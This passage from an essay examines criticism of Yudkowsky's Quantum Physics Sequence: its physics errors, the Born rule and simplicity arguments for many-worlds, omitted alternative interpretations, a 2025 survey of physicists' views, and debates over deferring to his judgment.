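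On LessWrong, two commenters with physics doctorates largely approved of the physics in the series. One said that anyone who thought they had learned quantum mechanics from it was a fool, but that few things in it were wrong. The other agreed but thought its advocacy for many-worlds made it less useful.

### Timeless physics

Another complaint is that Yudkowsky passes off speculation as established physics in his posts on time. They draw on the work of Julian Barbour, a physicist who argues that time is not a basic ingredient of the universe. The ordinary Schrödinger equation describes how a state Ψ changes with time t:

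iħ ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ

Here ħ is a constant and H represents the system's energy. Some attempts to combine quantum theory with gravity lead instead to HΨ = 0, an equation for the whole universe with no t in it. Barbour takes this equation literally. In his view, the state of the universe never changes, and people speak of a past because some configurations contain what look like records of others.

Physicists have not settled whether Barbour's proposal is right, and it is not textbook material, but Yudkowsky warns readers in *The Quantum Physics Sequence* that these posts are speculative. It is fairer to complain that the sequence gives the proposal too much space, because a beginner who has just learned about amplitudes can't judge it. One commenter who recommended the early posts would have replaced nearly all of this material with Richard Feynman's lecture on the principle of least action, a standard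 way of deriving the laws of motion.

### How much of it is wrong

In a later argument on LessWrong, one commenter claimed that Yudkowsky made errors far more often outside his expertise than his defenders supposed. A defender answered that many people with graduate training in quantum physics had checked the sequence and found no significant factual errors. He offered to bet that nobody could find a simple error that had not been addressed. The first commenter had just read the whole series with its comments and got the opposite impression, because they had found readers objecting wherever Yudkowsky departed from current physics.

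The outcome of such a bet would depend on what "addressed" means, since readers had pointed out the missing 1/√2 in the comments but the text still lacked it. Another candidate is the only error reported by a reader who searched the sequence for technical mistakes. Yudkowsky says that a wavefunction cannot become more concentrated, and cites Liouville's theorem, which describes how a spread of possible states evolves. The reader pointed out that quantum mechanics works equally well in reverse, so a wavefunction that can spread out can also contract. Yudkowsky had confused the spread within a quantum state with a person's uncertainty about which state a system is in.

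Some accusations go too far, such as one critic's doubt that Yudkowsky understood how an interferometer works or what happens when one route becomes slightly longer. In the text on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky mentions that the distance to a detector multiplies the amplitude by a further complex factor, and says he will ignore this for simplicity. The former physicist who was unmoved by the point about mixed states had helped to design about five atomic interferometers, and said that Yudkowsky kept reaching the same conclusions about physics as he had.

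## Whether many-worlds is the obvious choice, and what that says about experts

The sequence's arithmetic errors don't affect its main conclusion, because the choice between many-worlds and collapse doesn't depend on how photons behave at mirrors. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong contributor who has studied interpretations of quantum theory, criticizes that conclusion in *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*. Porter doubts that many-worlds is true, but mainly objects to the claim that it is obviously true. Someone could agree that it isn't obviously true and still think many-worlds is the most likely interpretation.

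### Recovering the Born rule

Yudkowsky says that many-worlds makes the same predictions as collapse with fewer laws. But the predictions come from the Born rule, which the Schrödinger equation does not contain. If ten photons each have a 1/9 probability of being absorbed by a sensor, there are 1,024 possible sequences of absorptions and passes, and in many-worlds all of them happen. Only 11 sequences, about 1 percent, contain at most one absorption, but the Born rule gives that result a probability of 69 percent. Another 252 sequences, about a quarter, contain exactly five absorptions, and the Born rule gives that result a probability of 0.24 percent. Experiments agree with the Born rule, so many-worlds would be wrong if each sequence were one world and people were equally likely to find themselves in any of them.

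Supporters usually reply that worlds can't be counted like this. *A case study in fooling oneself*, a LessWrong post, describes a reader asking how many worlds arise when outcomes have unequal probabilities. Another reader answered that there is no exact number, just as there is no exact number of ink blots in a messy picture. The post treats this answer as a dismissal of the question. The answer is reasonable as physics, because decoherence is gradual, but it doesn't explain why someone should expect the 8/9 branch eight times as strongly as the 1/9 branch.

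One common explanation relies on dividing the larger branch. Suppose that whenever the photon passes, something in the surroundings splits evenly into eight alternatives. There are then nine branches, each with a squared amplitude of 1/9, and the photon is absorbed in one of them, so counting branches gives the right answer. This assumes that branches with amplitudes of equal size are equally probable, and that splitting one branch doesn't change the probability of another. Both assumptions are plausible if branches have probabilities at all, which Stacey and his coauthors dispute. A many-worlds defender discussing Porter's post said that the Born rule follows once someone accepts that branches exist and have stable probabilities, but added, "It's getting that far that's the hard part."

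In the same discussion, Porter argued that supporters of many-worlds covertly reintroduce collapse as a rule for calculating, and that the Born rule should count toward the theory's complexity until someone derives it. Collapse theories need the Born rule too, so this argument doesn't favor them. But it does mean Yudkowsky can't treat many-worlds as just the Schrödinger equation.

### Measuring simplicity

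Yudkowsky measures simplicity by the length of a program that predicts the data, but he doesn't write out programs for the interpretations he compares. A LessWrong commenter with a physics doctorate tried to estimate their length and concluded that every interpretation needs complicated code to solve the Schrödinger equation and trivial code to apply the Born rule. Another commenter objected that collapse would need extra code to act across distances. The first commenter replied that a program that only calculates experimental results doesn't need that extra code.

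The physicist's point follows from how Solomonoff induction works, because the program has to produce one observer's data, such as a single sequence of sensor readings. A program that only evolves the quantum state produces every sequence, so it also needs a rule for their probabilities and a way to specify which one the observer saw. An absorption takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits to specify, and a pass takes log₂ (9/8) ≈ 0.17 bits. A typical record of 1,000 photons therefore takes about 503 bits, whether the programmer believes in many-worlds or in collapse. Yudkowsky could instead compare descriptions of the whole world, where a physical collapse would need an extra law. That is a sensible use of Occam's razor, but it is not the formal scheme he relies on, and it assumes that the quantum state is part of the world.

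One defender asked whether anyone would give even odds to the theory that each electron contains an undetectable angel. Nobody would, so this is a fair reply to people who think theories with identical predictions must be equally probable. It also works well against some collapse theories. In the best-known one, by GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, particles localize at random, which requires two new constants to set how often and how tightly they do so.

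The simplest theory can still be wrong. A critic on LessWrong noted that physicists who went by simplicity alone would have expected massless neutrinos, a cosmological constant of zero, and a single symmetry called SU(5) behind three of the fundamental forces. Experiments contradicted the first two and the simplest version of the third. These cases are a reason not to be nearly certain of a theory before the evidence comes in, even though a Bayesian would say that evidence should override a prior.

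### The alternatives left out

Porter also says the sequence reduces the debate to many-worlds versus collapse. Porter's main counterexample is John Cramer's transactional interpretation, which has a single world and causation that runs both forward and backward in time. A source sends "offer" waves forward to everything that might absorb the particle, and each possible absorber sends a "confirmation" wave back. One of these exchanges becomes the actual event, with a probability given by the confirmation wave. Porter doesn't particularly favor this view, but thinks many-worlds has no clear advantage over it.

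The transactional interpretation has problems of its own. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined particles that each have an equal chance of taking the left or the right path. One detector stands on the left path, with another behind it. If the near detector has not fired by the time a particle should have reached it, the far detector swings over to the right path. The far detector sends a confirmation wave only when it is on the right path, where it always detects the particle, yet the strength of its wave corresponds to a probability of 1/2. Cramer's supporters have proposed answers, but Yudkowsky would have needed to discuss difficulties like this one before declaring a winner.

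He would also have had to discuss David Bohm's theory, which keeps the Schrödinger equation, has no collapse, and adds particles that the quantum state guides. It requires an extra law and faster-than-light influences. But each experiment has one outcome, and probabilities come from people's ignorance of where the particles started. Many-worlds supporters reply that the guiding state still contains every branch, so Bohm's theory has all the worlds of many-worlds, plus particles. That is a good argument, but a Bohmian can answer that only the particles make up tables and people. A full comparison would also need to cover QBism and other views that don't treat the quantum state as physical.

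Yudkowsky later told a LessWrong reader that single-world alternatives were "uniformly unworkable", except perhaps in a simulation with limited computing time. The reader mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that gravity causes collapse. Yudkowsky said that he would cheer on anyone who funded a test, but that being testable didn't make the idea plausible. Another commenter pointed out that collapse could be fast and still continuous, so not all of Yudkowsky's eight objections apply to every version of collapse.

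### How far the known laws extend

In his 2012 blog post *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson accepts much of the simplicity argument. He calls many-worlds the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, if quantum mechanics describes the whole universe and no future discovery changes our understanding of it. But he rejects the comparison with Copernicus, which supporters such as the physicist David Deutsch use to suggest that only stubbornness keeps people from accepting many-worlds.

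Aaronson argued that it is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the center of the solar system, but easy to imagine one that would eliminate the other worlds. He described a proposed experiment to put a gravitational field into a superposition of two states that differ by about a Planck length, roughly 10⁻³⁵ meters. He expected it to confirm quantum mechanics, but nobody had tested the theory in that regime. If the predicted interference did not appear, he wrote, that single experiment would eliminate the parallel universes. The novelist Greg Egan commented that hidden parts of the gravitational field might destroy the interference through ordinary decoherence. Aaronson agreed, but said that if this decoherence were irreversible for fundamental reasons, he would no longer feel forced to believe in copies of himself.

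Aaronson had bet $100,000 that large quantum computers are compatible with the laws of physics. But he gave only about even odds that the linearity of quantum mechanics extends to everyday life and to the gravitational field of the whole universe. Yudkowsky assumes that it does unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. He is right that people need a reason to add exceptions to a law, but physicists have not worked out how to combine quantum mechanics with gravity, which is a reason for some doubt.

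Aaronson also questions whether it is parochial to regard our branch as special. Someone could fly above the solar system and see that the Earth is one planet among several, but nobody can look at all the branches from outside. The closest thing would be an interference experiment showing that a person had been in a superposition of two brain states, and he is not sure this is possible even in principle. A commenter suggested simulating the universe on a computer and looking at it from outside. But the simulation would follow whatever laws the programmer gave it, so it couldn't show that the real universe follows them.

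### What physicists think

In July 2025, Nature published the largest survey so far of physicists' views on how to interpret quantum mechanics. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025), reprinted in Scientific American, reported the results. Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and invited attendees of a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland to take part. More than 1,100 people responded.

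| Preferred interpretation | Share | Is collapse a physical event? |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | Supporters disagree |
| Epistemic (the theory describes knowledge or information) | 17% | No |
| Many-worlds | 15% | No |
| Bohm's theory | 7% | No |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | Yes |
| Relational (states describe relationships between systems) | 4% | No |

These figures support Porter's complaint. Of those who chose Copenhagen, 29 percent thought the wavefunction was real, which is about 10 percent of all respondents. Together with the supporters of many-worlds and spontaneous collapse, they make up about 30 percent of respondents. So roughly 70 percent held neither of the positions Yudkowsky compares.

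The Nature survey results also count against some of Yudkowsky's remarks about physicists. In the opening post he wrote that realism was probably the majority view among theoretical physicists, but only 36 percent of respondents thought the wavefunction was real, while 47 percent called it a useful tool and 8 percent a description of subjective beliefs. In a later comment, he said that in some polls a majority of theoretical physicists believed in many-worlds. One figure in circulation, 58 percent, comes from an unpublished poll cited in a book by the physicist Frank Tipler. The Nature survey can't give exact proportions for the profession, because not all respondents were theorists and fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, but it makes a many-worlds majority hard to believe.

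A poll can't show which interpretation is correct. Only 24 percent of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it merely adequate or useful. According to DrChinese's forum post about the data, *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, 3 percent of all respondents were confident in many-worlds. If that is right, only about a fifth of those who prefer many-worlds share Yudkowsky's confidence.

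Some of the results fit Yudkowsky's claim that physicists inherited their views by historical accident. Respondents who chose the same interpretation often disagreed on follow-up questions, which suggests that many had not thought much about it. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, the physicist Robert Spekkens says that many Copenhagen supporters accept its philosophy without examining it. Only 20 percent of respondents who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen. Yudkowsky also blames senior physicists who grew up with Copenhagen, but CERN Courier reports diverse views in every generation.

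### Whether the case shows a better method

Yudkowsky wanted the case to show that good reasoning can get ahead of the scientific community. When people treat many-worlds as his eccentric theory, he answers that Everett, Bryce DeWitt and other physicists developed it, and that he is only a foot soldier in their long fight. He says his contributions are explaining the subject to outsiders, showing where critics misuse probability theory, and speaking more bluntly than physicists can.

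Yudkowsky is right that many-worlds is a respectable view, but this makes the case a poor example of amateurs outdoing experts, because physicists proposed many-worlds and did most of the work on it. His own addition is the claim that the question is closed, which is the part of his position he has the least evidence for.

The writer Chris Hallquist criticized Yudkowsky on similar grounds in an essay that accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality". Hallquist accepted that many-worlds was reasonable and that a dedicated amateur could hold strong opinions about it, but he objected that Yudkowsky had not told readers to study physicists who disagreed. He also argued that even if a perfect reasoner could do without the rules of science, people are not perfect reasoners, and that they usually have to become experts before they can get ahead of the experts.

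In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, defended Yudkowsky at length. He pointed out that the opening post warns readers that other views exist. Yudkowsky had also told readers in a comment to check a textbook, read Feynman or ask a physicist they trusted. The warning and the comment answer the complaint about disclosure. Alexander did not discuss the physics, but he said he found Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and conceded that confidence suitable for an Oxford professor might not suit a self-taught amateur.

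Alexander argued that clear thinking is a separate skill that scientists rarely study. He described asking two leading psychiatrists the same question and getting opposite answers, each supposedly obvious. He also offered a substitute for the quantum example: a well-conducted analysis of parapsychology studies that found evidence for psychic powers, with odds against chance of billions to one. He argued that people should still doubt the result because psychic powers are so improbable to begin with. The example is a good illustration of why priors matter, but most scientists already reject psychic powers, so it doesn't show rationalists doing better than scientists.

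Readers of Porter's post looked for other substitutes, such as Copernicus against Ptolemy, or general relativity before experiments confirmed it. One reader remarked that any current example would be controversial, because most scientists would have to disagree with the method's conclusion. Historical examples avoid that problem, but it is easy to pick the winning theory in hindsight. A convincing test would need predictions made before the questions were settled, and the dispute over many-worlds is not settled.

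The sequence may still be useful for teaching. Aspden (2021), in *Yudkowsky on physics*, replied to a claim that it had not changed the mind of anyone with relevant knowledge. Aspden had taken university courses in quantum mechanics and could solve all the exam questions, but the theory had made no sense as an account of the world. This is evidence that the sequence offers something a standard course can lack, but not that its conclusion is right.

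### The motives of critics

Some rationalists have discounted criticism of the sequence because of who made it. In a LessWrong discussion about finding an independent reviewer, participants complained that hostile comments seemed motivated and that one critic said little of substance when pressed. They argued that the reviewer should be a physicist who accepts many-worlds, since one who rejected it would be looking for faults. That requirement would exclude Stacey, who is a QBist. No rationalist appears to have replied to him by name.

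The suggestion makes some sense if the aim is only to check the mathematics. But a physicist who accepts many-worlds also has a motive to go easy on an ally. Such a reviewer might catch a wrong factor at a mirror but miss that the sequence leaves out the main alternatives. People who were not persuaded by the argument for many-worlds are often best placed to explain what is wrong with it.

Porter faced a similar accusation. A commenter said that Porter really objected to many-worlds because it would rule out Porter's belief that quantum effects explain consciousness. Porter replied that the proposed explanation relies on entanglement, which also exists in many-worlds. Whatever Porter's motives, the sequence omits the transactional interpretation.

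Motives matter more when a critic gives no details, as in the forum comment that Stacey probably wrote. Readers can then only decide whether to trust the author, and some suspicion is fair. Stacey's papers, however, contain arguments that people can assess without knowing anything about him. The charge of overconfidence also doesn't come only from opponents of many-worlds. One LessWrong reader with some formal training in quantum mechanics had always preferred many-worlds and thought parts of the sequence were better than a professor's lectures, but would never have called the interpretation the only truth.

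### The debate over deference

In 2022 the sequence came up in an argument about artificial intelligence on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other established researchers. Yudkowsky had helped found the field, but Garfinkel thought that his record of dramatic, overconfident predictions offset this. Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked in the post, and later conceded that he had not done enough there to support this conclusion. One critic replied that original thinkers inevitably have mixed records, and that people should defer to them more on which ideas to take seriously than on exact probabilities.

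In the comments, one participant cited the quantum sequence as further evidence that Yudkowsky is overconfident. A many-worlds supporter answered that if the interpretation is correct, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for being so sure. The participant replied that confidence can exceed the evidence even when the belief is true, and imagined someone who says 0.9999999 when the evidence supports only 0.999. Under a standard rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens, the extra confidence gains about 0.001 bits if the belief is true and loses about 13 bits if it is false. The numbers were invented, and Yudkowsky never gave one for many-worlds, so the example shows how he could be overconfident but doesn't prove that he was.

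Another commenter, who knew the physics well, thought Yudkowsky was probably right about collapse but too sure that the unobserved branches exist. They also thought the sequence overstated how unusual its view was, since some apparent opponents only disliked talk of "worlds" and were content to say that there is just the quantum state. The commenter didn't think the sequence belonged in a track record, because nothing had happened since 2008 to show whether Yudkowsky was right.
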